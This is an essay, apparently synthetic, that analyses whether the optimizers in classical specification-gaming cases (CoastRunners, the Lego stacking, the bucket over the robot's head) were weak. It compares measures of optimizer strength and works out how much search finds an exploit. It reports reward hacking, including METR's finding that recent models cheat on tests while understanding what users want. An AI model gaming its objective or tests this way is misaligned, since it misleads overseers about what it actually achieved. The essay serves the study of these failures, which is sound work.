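# Were the optimizers in classical specification gaming weak? Narrow search power and general capability

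## The classical cases and the argument that their optimizers were weak

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores highly on an objective without achieving what the designers intended. The usual definition comes from Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a post by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. They compare it to a student who gets good marks by copying another student's homework instead of learning the material. By then they had collected about 60 examples from AI research. The best-known examples are older than today's language models. They come from evolutionary algorithms and early reinforcement learning agents, which both improve by trial and error, and most occurred in simulators and video games.

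People who worry about advanced AI often cite these classical cases as an early warning. A sceptic can reply that the programs were weak and their environments buggy, so the cases reveal little about far more capable systems. The strength of that reply depends on whether "weak" means poor at finding a high score within one task or unable to do much outside that task.

An optimizer is any process that generates candidate solutions and favours those with a higher score, whether or not it understands the task. The objective is what the optimizer is scored on, such as a reward, a fitness function or a suite of software tests. The intended goal is what the designers wanted the objective to stand for. An exploit is a behaviour or design that scores highly because of a flaw in the objective or the environment.

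### How the two kinds of optimizer work

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidates. Each candidate is a string of numbers that fixes a design, such as the limb lengths and joint timings of a simulated robot. A program runs every candidate and computes its fitness, such as the distance the robot covers in ten seconds. It then discards the low scorers and copies the high scorers with small random changes (mutations), often combining parts of two parents. The copies form the next generation, and the process repeats hundreds or thousands of times. No step describes walking, so a body that slides or tumbles is copied as often as one that walks the same distance.

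A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, in response. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. At first the policy is close to random. Over many attempts, training shifts it toward the actions that led to more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores the policy. In symbols, training pushes the policy toward a high value of

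$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers' wishes enter this sum only through the rewards. If the cleaning robot's reward goes up as visible clutter goes down, hiding things in the wrong cupboards pays as well as putting them away. When the objective is a reward, researchers call this kind of gaming reward hacking.

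*Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018), an early master list that covers both kinds of optimizer, counts only clear hacks as specification gaming, not solutions that are merely poor. A robot that falls over because it has not learnt to walk is failing at the task, but one that has learnt to fall because falling scores better than walking is gaming the objective.

### The CoastRunners boat race

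CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Researchers at OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for reinforcement learning systems, assuming that a player's score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

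The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn the boat in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. On average, it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

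Circling the lagoon scores more than racing if the targets reappear fast enough and the run lasts long enough. Suppose one lap of the lagoon takes $T$ seconds and the three targets together are worth $p$ points. A boat that circles for $t$ seconds collects roughly $pt/T$ points, so its score keeps growing for as long as the run lasts. A boat that races collects points only from the targets it passes before it finishes, so the length of the course limits its score.

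The game worked correctly, but OpenAI had made a wrong assumption about what the score meant. Krakovna and colleagues later described the points as a shaping reward, which designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. According to OpenAI, however, the objective was the game's ordinary score, and the researchers had added nothing to it.

The 20 percent figure is only a rough comparison with human players, because OpenAI did not report whether they were trying to score points or win the race. Those who were racing would have left points behind in the lagoon. The figure still shows that the agent was good at collecting points.

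### The argument in premises

The weak-optimizer argument concludes that cases like this one say little about advanced AI. It has two independent parts, one about environments and one about optimizers:

1. The classical cases depended on flaws in the objective or the environment.
2. Advanced AI will work in settings that lack flaws of that kind.
3. The optimizers in the classical cases were weak.
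4. A strong optimizer would not settle on exploits of that kind.
5. Therefore the classical cases say little about whether advanced AI will game its objectives.

Premises 1 and 2 would support the conclusion alone, because if the flaws are gone, it does not matter how good the optimizer is. Premises 3 and 4 would also be enough, since an optimizer that ignores exploits can work safely in a flawed setting. A critic defending the classical cases as evidence therefore has to answer both pairs, because showing that the real world is full of loopholes would not refute premise 4.

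### Bugs and failures of abstraction

Krakovna and colleagues raise the environment objection in order to answer it. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk, but a quirk in the simulated physics let it hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead. They grant that such cases can seem amusing and irrelevant to the real world, "where there are no simulator bugs".

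Krakovna and colleagues argue that the bug matters less than the mistake behind it, which they call a failure of abstraction. The designers had a simplified picture of the environment, and the agent's behaviour came to depend on a point where that picture was wrong. The same can happen without a simulator. A team that builds a traffic optimisation system might assume, probably without realising it, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. Krakovna and colleagues expect designers to make more such assumptions as tasks grow too complex for anyone to consider every detail.

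Krakovna and colleagues also describe reward tampering, a problem that a sandboxed simulator rules out. In the real world, the objective exists physically, as a reward function on a computer or as preferences in someone's head, so an agent may be able to change it. In their example, a traffic system could raise its score by giving useful directions, or by nudging people to prefer destinations that are easier to reach.

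This is a strong reply to premise 2, though it is an argument by analogy and its traffic system is hypothetical. It also depends on the optimizer's ability, because the security hole in the traffic network matters only if the agent is, in their words, "sufficiently clever" to find it. The reply therefore does not help settle the dispute over premises 3 and 4.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, adds some evidence from outside simulators. She agrees that most clear examples come from toy environments like CoastRunners, but describes a healthcare screening system, in use from 2019, that was trained to predict the cost of care as a proxy for illness. Because Black patients had less access to care, less money was spent on them, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The case shows that real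 deployments can have flawed objectives, but it is less useful as evidence about exploits because the system reproduced a bias in its data rather than discovering a trick by trial and error.

Hadshar concludes that the evidence for some degree of specification gaming is strong, but that it is unclear how severe the problem will become. To cause large-scale harm, a flawed objective would have to look good enough for people to deploy the system in a high-stakes setting and then lead it far from the intended goal. She also interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, none of them sceptics, and several said that empirical evidence was only a small part of their reasons for concern. They give more weight to conceptual arguments, which would hold even if the weak-optimizer argument were completely right.

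### Who says the optimizers were weak

Premises 3 and 4 are harder to attribute to any particular critic. The philosopher David Thorstad comes closest. His *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the claim that AI agents with many different goals would seek catastrophic amounts of power, and discusses two classical cases along the way. In one, an agent rewarded according to how few dry tomatoes it could see put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In the other, a system that was supposed to stack a Lego brick learnt to tip it on end instead.

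Thorstad accepts that rewards can go badly wrong when designers have to hard-code them as simple instructions. But he denies that we can assume without argument that a superintelligent agent would have "such a primitive understanding of morality or human instructions". To illustrate, he told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect all humans with tumours to speed up research, it answered no and gave moral reasons.

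He adds that many examples of goal misgeneralization, a related failure, "rely crucially on the use of very simple systems". In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns a goal that fits its training, then pursues it in new situations where it is the wrong goal.

This is close to premises 3 and 4, but Thorstad accepts that some reward misspecification will occur and escape detection. He disputes the inference from this to catastrophe. His GPT-4o exchange is also weak evidence for premise 4, because it shows what a model says about a hypothetical case, which may differ from what it does when a score is at stake.

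METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, suggests in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that limited capability could explain the historical cases. The CoastRunners agent had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented or how people meant the game to be played, so it could not have known that it was gaming anything. A sceptic could use this explanation, but METR draws the opposite conclusion and reports that modern language models can describe what their users want and still cheat on its tests.

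The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agree that the boat agent's design is notorious. It uses reinforcement learning to optimize a single, possibly flawed objective over a long horizon. But they think agents of this design "will be more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in open-ended real-world settings.

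They also expect ordinary caution to filter such systems out. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible breaks traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, people will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with an important decision. This filter depends on people noticing the bad behaviour in early tests. It is not evidence about whether a stronger optimizer would find fewer exploits, so it gives a sceptic a separate reason for calm but does not support premise 4.

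Other sceptics do not discuss the classical cases. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, objects to the literature on AI accidents because it relies on toy thought experiments and fuzzy concepts such as "optimization power". Dharna and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the old failures persist in modern models and that the models' new abilities can "supercharge" these failures.

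None of these critics asserts all four premises or argues that the classical optimizers were poor at search. The full weak-optimizer argument is a reconstruction from an objection that DeepMind's researchers stated in order to rebut it and from remarks critics made while arguing about something else.

### Two readings of "weak"

Garfinkel's complaint about fuzzy concepts applies equally to the word "weak" in premise 3, which could mean either low search power or low general capability. Search power is how good a solution an optimizer reaches within one search space, judged by the objective it was given. General capability is the ability to do well across many different tasks with little trial and error on each.

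An optimizer can have a great deal of narrow search power and almost no general capability, or the reverse. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had enormous search power on a Go board and could do nothing else. Someone playing CoastRunners for the first time steers badly but knows what a race is and can guess what the designers wanted. The CoastRunners agent looks strong in search power, judging by its score, and very weak in general capability. Researchers also have several formal measures of strength, and these may not agree with each other either.

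Premise 4 has to change along with the meaning of premise 3. If the classical optimizers had low search power, the argument needs this version:

- **4a.** A better searcher, working on the same objective, would have reached the intended solution and left the exploit behind.

4a holds only where the intended solution scores higher than the exploit. If the exploit scores as well or better, extra search gives the optimizer no reason to abandon it. In CoastRunners, for example, the lagoon outscored the normal course. In the Lego case, Krakovna and colleagues report that the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and that flipping the brick over was much easier than picking it up and placing it on the blue one. That ease may suggest a poor searcher, but it doesn't show that a better one would abandon the flip, which would also require stacking to score higher. Krakovna and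 colleagues expect the reverse of 4a in some cases. They say a very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a poorer one would miss, while the poorer one stays closer to what the designers wanted. They give reasoning for this but cite no experiment.

If the classical optimizers had low general capability, the argument needs something else:

- **4b.** An optimizer that understands the intended goal will pursue it, even where an exploit would score higher.

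Thorstad's remarks and an idea in the original CoastRunners post both support this version. OpenAI suggested training an agent on many similar games so that it could infer a "common sense" reward, such as finishing the race, as a human player does. OpenAI also warned that an agent that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly infer that leaving the road matters little even when the stakes are higher.

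4b involves two steps, because the optimizer has to recognise the intended goal and that recognition has to govern what it does. In OpenAI's proposal the second step is built in, since the inferred reward replaces the game's score as the objective. If an agent understands racing perfectly but its training still rewards only hitting targets, its knowledge of the game could just as easily help it find the lagoon sooner.

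Evidence for one version does not carry over to the other. The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, but this supports premise 3 only in the sense of low general capability. It doesn't show whether more search would have brought the boat to the finish line. Proof that the lagoon loop was the highest-scoring strategy in the game would refute 4a for that case but would not affect 4b.

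## Ways to measure how strong an optimizer is

Measures of an optimizer's strength include how rare a result it reaches, how many kinds of problem it can handle, and how much trial and error it needs. Whether premise 3 is true depends on which measure a sceptic has in mind.

### Bits of optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, proposed a measure of search power in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It needs a set $Y$ of possible outcomes and a ranking of them from worst to best. Suppose an optimizer reaches the outcome $x$. Its optimization power, in bits, is

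$$-\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes in } Y \text{ ranked at least as high as } x}{\text{total number of outcomes in } Y}.$$

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of an optimizer that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes, or one in four, are at least that good, so the result measures 2 bits. Each extra bit halves that fraction, and a one-in-a-million result measures $\log_2(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 19.9$ bits.

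Counting works if there are finitely many outcomes and all are equally likely by chance. Otherwise, the fraction is replaced by the probability of doing at least as well without an optimizer. The review calls the probabilities of outcomes without an optimizer the default distribution.

The result also depends on how the policies are ranked. Suppose that only one random policy in a million would match the CoastRunners agent's score. If the policies are ranked by score, the agent gets about 20 bits. If they are ranked by whether they finish the race, it gets 0 bits, because it circles a lagoon and never finishes, so every other policy does at least as well. Ranking them by distance along the course might give it 1 bit, if half of the random policies get at least as far.

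These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not report how random policies score, but the contrast does not depend on the exact figures. The 0 bits come from the gap between the objective and the intended goal, not from a failure to search. Premise 4a is about a better searcher working on the same objective, so the relevant ranking is the one by score.

Some classical exploits would score below 20 bits. If one in a hundred random sequences of arm movements tips over the Lego brick, the agent that learnt to flip it scores fewer than 7 bits. Its success is poor evidence of search power, because random movements can so easily produce the same result.

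The default distribution is hard to choose, and the measured strength of an optimizer depends on it. A boat steered by random button presses rarely gets anywhere, so almost any trained agent would score many bits by comparison. The same agent would score far fewer if the default were a group of experienced human players. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thinks that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem, because it amounts to knowing which tasks are easy and which are hard.

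*How to measure optimisation power*, another LessWrong post, objects that bits measure how hard a solution is to find by chance, not how good it is. A solution could be ten thousand bits harder to find and only slightly better. A commenter there adds that bits indicate little about the sophistication of the method. One program solves subtraction problems, and another finds true-or-false settings that satisfy any logical formula, a task with no known fast general method. If someone chose the problems so that a random guess was equally likely to solve either kind, both programs would receive the same number of bits, although the second would be a far greater achievement.

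This would be a serious fault in a measure of intelligence, but Yudkowsky did not offer it as one. He ends his essay by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which adds breadth and economy to the number of bits. (Alexander Pan and colleagues later used "optimization power" differently, for resources such as an agent's network size and training time.)

### Universal intelligence

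The LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization* notes that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had great optimization power in chess and almost none in any other field. The same was true of AlphaGo in Go.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of breadth in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned it into a formula:

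$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, defined by how it chooses its next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$.
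- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for about a thousandth and a 30-bit environment for about a billionth.

Deep Blue collects a high reward in chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue does badly in almost all others. Legg and Hutter therefore rate it very low, below a simple program that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, takes that action nine times in ten, and otherwise acts at random. This program would be hopeless at chess, but it can learn simple regularities in many environments.

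A trained CoastRunners policy would do badly for the same reason as Deep Blue. But the definition gives no reason to expect generally capable agents to leave exploits alone. Legg and Hutter make the goal part of the environment, as whatever produces reward, so an agent that circles the lagoon for points is achieving its goal. If CoastRunners is one of the environments in the sum, with its points rescaled to fit the limit of 1, circling the lagoon raises an agent's universal intelligence and finishing the race for fewer points lowers it. The agent with the highest possible $\Upsilon$, a theoretical construction called AIXI, always chooses the action with the greatest expected future reward. Universal intelligence therefore does not support premise 4b.

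Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ exactly, because no program can compute $K$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. Legg and Hutter don't know how highly a human would score. They suggest that the brain may be so specialised for human senses that some machine learning algorithms would score almost as highly.

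The weighting is also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify it by Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Different weights could change how two agents rank.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

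*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Chollet argues that a measure of intelligence should capture the difference between two systems that play a game equally well when one practised for an afternoon and the other for thousands of years. The measure also has to account for the knowledge each system started with and how far the new situations differ from those it has already met.

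Skill alone is a misleading measure because developers can raise it by writing their own knowledge into the program or supplying more training data. Chollet's example is a large lookup table that stores game situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its action. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, although it can barely generalise.

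OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of play in the team game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Chollet counts this as high skill and poor generalisation, and the same description fits classical game-playing agents like the CoastRunners boat.

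But Chollet's framework also separates the trained program from the process that produces it. He calls the frozen network that plays one game a "skill program", and the algorithm that can generate and train such networks an "intelligent system". For the weak-optimizer argument, the relevant optimizer is the training process that found the lagoon, not the finished boat policy. Judging that process by the policy, which could do only one thing, makes it look less general than it was, because the same training method can learn many games. Similarly, an evolved robot body may only be able to slide across the floor, but the evolutionary algorithm that produced it will work on any design that a program can vary and score.

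Even so, the classical training processes were weak by Chollet's standard because they acquired skill inefficiently. They usually started each task with random behaviour and needed a very large number of attempts.

He does not think this protected them from exploits, or that only machines find them. He writes that once someone has fixed the objective, the process of developing a solution will be "prone to taking all shortcuts available", whether that process is a training algorithm or human research. His example is Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions, where people with plenty of general intelligence often win with models so specialised for the contest's metric that nobody can use them on the real problem.

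Chollet's definition has critics. He designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test for intelligence as he defined it, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a test may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. Looking beyond raw performance has still proved useful. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for the puzzles, reports that some with similar accuracy differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

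### Results per trial and per unit of computation

Bits of optimization don't account for the resources used to achieve them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay *Optimization* (2008) points out that trying everything is usually the best algorithm if time, resources and the number of evaluations don't count. In the essay, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used.

Random search, which draws candidates independently and keeps the best, is a useful baseline. The best of $n$ draws lands, on average, in roughly the top $1/n$ of the possibilities, so random search achieves about $\log_2 n$ bits. A thousand draws give about 10 bits and a million give about 20, with each further bit requiring twice as many draws.

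Suppose an evolutionary algorithm runs 100 candidates for 500 generations, or 50,000 trials. Random search would reach between 15 and 16 bits with the same number of trials. If the evolutionary algorithm reaches 30 bits, it has used roughly 20,000 times fewer trials than random search, which would have needed about a billion. If it reaches only 15 bits, selection has not improved on random search.

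Dividing by time instead of trials can give a very different answer. Richard Kennaway, commenting on MinibearRex's 2012 repost of *Measuring Optimization Power*, asked whether the measure should be bits per second. He then objected that this figure rises with hardware speed, and that running a desk calculator a billion times faster wouldn't make it intelligent. Speed still matters for predicting whether a search will find an exploit within a given time.

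Natural selection is the extreme case of a cheap method that wastes trials. In *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007), Yudkowsky uses two standard approximations from population genetics to show how slow it is. Let $s$ be the advantage of a mutation, so that its bearers have $1+s$ times as many offspring as others, and let $N$ be the size of the population. Then:

$$\text{probability that the mutation spreads to everyone} \approx 2s,$$

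$$\text{generations it takes, if it does} \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}.$$

Even a mutation with a large advantage, 3 percent, has only a 6 percent chance of spreading. If it does spread, it takes about 768 generations to reach everyone in a population of 100,000.

Designs with several interdependent parts take much longer to evolve. Suppose gene B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to animals that already have gene A. While 1 percent of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05 percent, and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent. In practice, A has to become common before B can spread. Natural selection can't favor A because it will make B useful later, whereas a human programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

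Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid but stresses that it works. Given enough time, it produced the butterfly, which human engineers could not match with any self-replicating machine of that size. Evolution is also broad. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, he observes that a bee can't work out how to build a dam and a beaver can't work out how to build a hive, but evolution produced both animals. He argues that, until recently, animal brains were less general than the process that made them.

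Classical evolutionary algorithms are inefficient, like natural evolution, but they run through generations much faster. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 essay notes that hundreds of rounds of testing may be worthwhile if each round uses few resources. If a simulator gets through one generation a minute, 768 generations take less than 13 hours. Programmers can also make selection much harsher than it is in nature, so a good design can spread through the population in far fewer generations. An optimizer that learns little from each trial can therefore still reach a very good score.

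Running more trials can't always make up for inefficient search. According to another comment on the essay, genetic algorithms, a common type of evolutionary algorithm, can compete with humans at adjusting a shape to meet dozens of criteria at once or at writing very short programs. They fail on anything larger because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. That judgement dates from 2007, but it suggests that inefficiency matters most when a solution, whether intended or an exploit, needs many parts that are useless separately.

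### Why strength depends on the problem

The no free lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved in the 1990s, put a limit on all talk of strong and weak optimizers. They consider a finite set of candidates and a finite set of possible scores. An objective $f$ assigns a score to each candidate. Let $d_m$ be the list of scores that an algorithm has seen after testing $m$ different candidates. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

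$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2),$$

where the sum runs over every possible objective and counts each one equally. In other words, all algorithms perform the same on average, including random search.

To see why, suppose there are three candidates, each with a score of 0 or 1, which makes eight possible objectives. An algorithm that can test two candidates will find a 1 under six of the eight, whichever it tests first and however it chooses the second. Among the four objectives that give the first candidate a 0, each of the other candidates scores 1 under two, so the first result gives no information about where to look next. An algorithm that moves towards higher scores therefore does no better, on average, than one that moves towards lower scores.

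The theorems assume that every objective is equally likely and that algorithms never test the same candidate twice. They also count only tests, not the computation between them. The first assumption fails in practice because, as Chollet notes, the problems that arise in our universe are not a uniform sample of all possible problems. Most objectives in the full set are random lists of scores, in which similar designs get unrelated scores. With robot bodies, however, a slightly longer leg usually changes the distance covered only slightly. Local search, which makes small changes and keeps those that help, does well on problems of this kind because good candidates tend to lie near other good ones.

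How well people solve a problem also depends on whether their method suits it. Chollet's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of points. People find nearly optimal routes when there are few points on a flat map. When asked for the *longest* route, they do worse than a very simple rule based on always choosing the farthest point.

So an optimizer can only be called strong relative to a class of problems. The theorems show that any difference between an evolutionary algorithm and an engineer at designing robots comes from how well their methods suit the task, not that the two are equally good at it. An algorithm could be weak at writing large programs and strong at adjusting joint timings, and only the second would matter for a robot that learnt to slide. The theorems also treat intended solutions and exploits alike, as candidates with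 scores.

### Four optimizers compared

Language-model agents are harder to classify than the classical systems because they combine broad knowledge with trial and error. *optany unified text optimization can outperform specialized systems* (2026) tested a single system that uses a language model to improve any text, such as a program, against a scoring function. The system cut the cost of cloud scheduling by 40 percent and matched AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that pairs language models with evolutionary search, at packing circles into a space. Its performance comes partly from the model's knowledge and partly from repeated scoring.

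The ratings below are rough judgements, since nobody has run all four kinds of optimizer through the same tests.

| Optimizer | Bits on the given objective | Breadth | Efficiency at acquiring new skills | Result per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical evolutionary algorithm | Often high where small changes help and trials are cheap; low for large designs with interdependent parts | Low for the evolved design; wider for the algorithm, which can work on any design a program can score | Low: it usually starts each task from random candidates | Low: it changes designs blindly, though selection can beat random search by a wide margin |
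| Classical game-playing agent | High in its own game: the CoastRunners agent outscored human players on average | Very low for the trained policy; wider for the training method | Low: OpenAI Five needed 45,000 years of play for a restricted version of one game | Low: training draws a small correction from each attempt |
| Human engineer | High in familiar fields; poor at tasks such as very large routing problems | High on human tasks; unknown on Legg and Hutter's scale | High: Chollet uses human learning as his reference point | High: an engineer can plan many parts together before testing any |
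| Current language-model agent | High where it can score repeated attempts, as in circle packing | High for a machine: one system can work on scheduling, packing and other tasks | Disputed: vast training data makes it hard to separate learning ability from stored knowledge | Probably high compared with blind mutation, but each trial takes far more computation |

The classical systems look weak when measured by breadth, efficiency at acquiring skills, or result per trial, although their training methods were broader than the policies and designs they produced. Measuring bits of optimization on the given objective does not support calling them weak in cases like CoastRunners, where the agent's score was very high. A simple exploit like flipping the Lego brick may have taken few bits.

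A sceptic who relies on premise 4b can use the low ratings for breadth and learning to support premise 3, but the ratings help much less if the sceptic relies on premise 4a. An inefficient optimizer that can run many trials may reach the same score as an efficient one, only later. Its inefficiency explains an exploit only if the search ended too early, and searching for longer or with a better method would show whether it did.

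## Theory: when simple search can find a flaw in an objective

An optimizer finds an exploit if it generates one and keeps it because of its score. How much search this takes depends on how common the exploit is among the candidates and whether the intermediate candidates leading to it score progressively higher.

### Independent draws

Random search is the simplest case. Suppose that a share $p$ of all candidates exploit a flaw and that these score higher than everything else. One draw misses them with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The search therefore finds an exploit with probability

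$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If one candidate in a thousand is an exploit, a thousand draws find one about 63% of the time and three thousand draws about 95% of the time. If only one candidate in a million is an exploit, a thousand draws find one about 0.1% of the time.

More search makes this kind of gaming more likely, which is the opposite of premise 4a. The result changes if the intended solution scores higher still. Let $q$ be the share of candidates that achieve the intended goal. The search now returns an exploit only if it draws at least one exploit and no intended solution, which has probability

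$$(1-q)^n-(1-p-q)^n.$$

Suppose exploits make up 1% of candidates and intended solutions 0.01%, and intended solutions score higher. A search that keeps the best-scoring candidate returns an exploit 63% of the time with a hundred draws, 90% with a thousand, 37% with ten thousand, and less than 0.01% with a hundred thousand. Premise 4a is right about the last two cases.

Developers apply the same procedure to language models under the name best-of-$n$. They draw $n$ answers from a model and keep the one with the highest score. Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far this moves the output from the model's usual answers. For each answer, they divide its probability after selection by its probability before and take the logarithm, then average over the answers that selection returns.

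A short calculation gives the size of the shift. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's answers that score below a given answer. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so the divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$, or $\log n+(n-1)$ times the average of $\log u$. That last average is $-1/n$, so the total is

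$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n=1000$ this is $6.91-1.00$, or about 5.9 nats, the unit for natural logarithms (about 8.5 bits).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which several earlier papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. After a few draws, selection almost always returns the better answer, so further draws change little and the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when every answer is so rare that the $n$ draws seldom repeat one.

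The bound grows slowly, reaching only 12.8 nats at a million draws. But a small divergence does little to prevent an exploit. In the first example above, a thousand draws raise the exploit's probability from 0.1% to 63%, with a divergence of at most 5.9 nats.

### Exploits that take several steps

Many exploits work only if several steps all go right. Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps, and a random try gets each step right one time in ten. A blind search has to get all 20 right at once, which takes about $10^{20}$ tries on average. If each correct step raises the score and the optimizer keeps that step, each one takes about ten tries and the whole exploit takes about 200.

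In intermediate cases, the score rises only after every $k$ correct steps. The search then has to find $20/k$ blocks, each of which takes about $10^k$ tries.

| Correct steps needed before the score rises | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 400,000 |
| 10 | 20 billion |
| 20 | $10^{20}$ |

At a million tries a second, the search with ten-step gaps takes under six hours. Without any intermediate signal, the search has no improvements to keep, so it does no better than blind guessing and takes about three million years.

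In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) made the same point with a safe. Its lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar guessing blindly would need about fifty billion billion tries on average, but only 500 if the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting. The burglar is no cleverer in the second case. Simon warned that the example may exaggerate how much shorter the search becomes in biological evolution, because every arrangement of the safe's parts is equally likely.

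In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how much intermediate rewards matter. They used Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for computing time. Programs earned extra time by performing logical operations on pairs of 32-bit inputs. The hardest operation, EQU, reports which bits of the two inputs match, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

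EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when eight simpler operations also earned rewards. It evolved in none of 50 when only EQU earned a reward, even though those populations tested more programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). The researchers wanted EQU to evolve, but selection works the same way for exploits.

In further runs, the researchers removed the reward for one or two of the simpler operations at a time, and EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations. In three of the original 23 successes, EQU depended on the mutation immediately before it, which had lowered the program's fitness. A local search can therefore succeed with some intermediate rewards missing, and if it tolerates temporary losses, it can cross some small dips in fitness.

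Mathematicians have worked out the cost of such gaps for very simple evolutionary algorithms. One standard algorithm keeps a single string of $n$ bits. It copies the string, flips each bit with probability $1/n$, and keeps the copy if it scores at least as well. Doerr (2020), in *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics*, collects results for several kinds of objective:

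- If the score counts the correct bits, the algorithm needs about $e\,n\ln n$ tests. For 100 bits, that is about 1,250.
- If only one string scores and all others tie, it needs about $1.6\times 2^n$ tests, or $2\times10^{30}$ for 100 bits. Blind search is slightly faster.
- If the score leads away from the best string, the number of tests can grow like $n^n$, or $10^{200}$ for 100 bits. Blind search is then far better.

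Another standard objective has a single gap, where $k$ bits have to change together before the score improves. Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, estimates that crossing it takes around $n^k$ tests, where $n$ is the number of bits. With 100 bits, a gap of three takes around a million tests and a gap of ten around $10^{20}$.

A different method can sometimes avoid the gap. Lehre designed a puzzle in which the solver must select as many points on a ring as possible without selecting two neighbours. The solver receives only scores, with no information about which points are neighbours. Among selections that break the rule, every additional point raises the score, so small changes that improve the score lead away from the solution. The number of tests the simple algorithm needs grows exponentially with the number of points.

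Claude Fable 5.1, a language model made by Anthropic, designed a method that needs only around $n^2$ tests, with a computer-checked proof. It tests points in pairs, because a pair's score shows whether the two points are neighbours. It uses these results to trace the ring, then selects every second point. The method tests pairs for the information they give, although they are far from good answers. A search that favours candidates only for their scores would be unlikely to test them.

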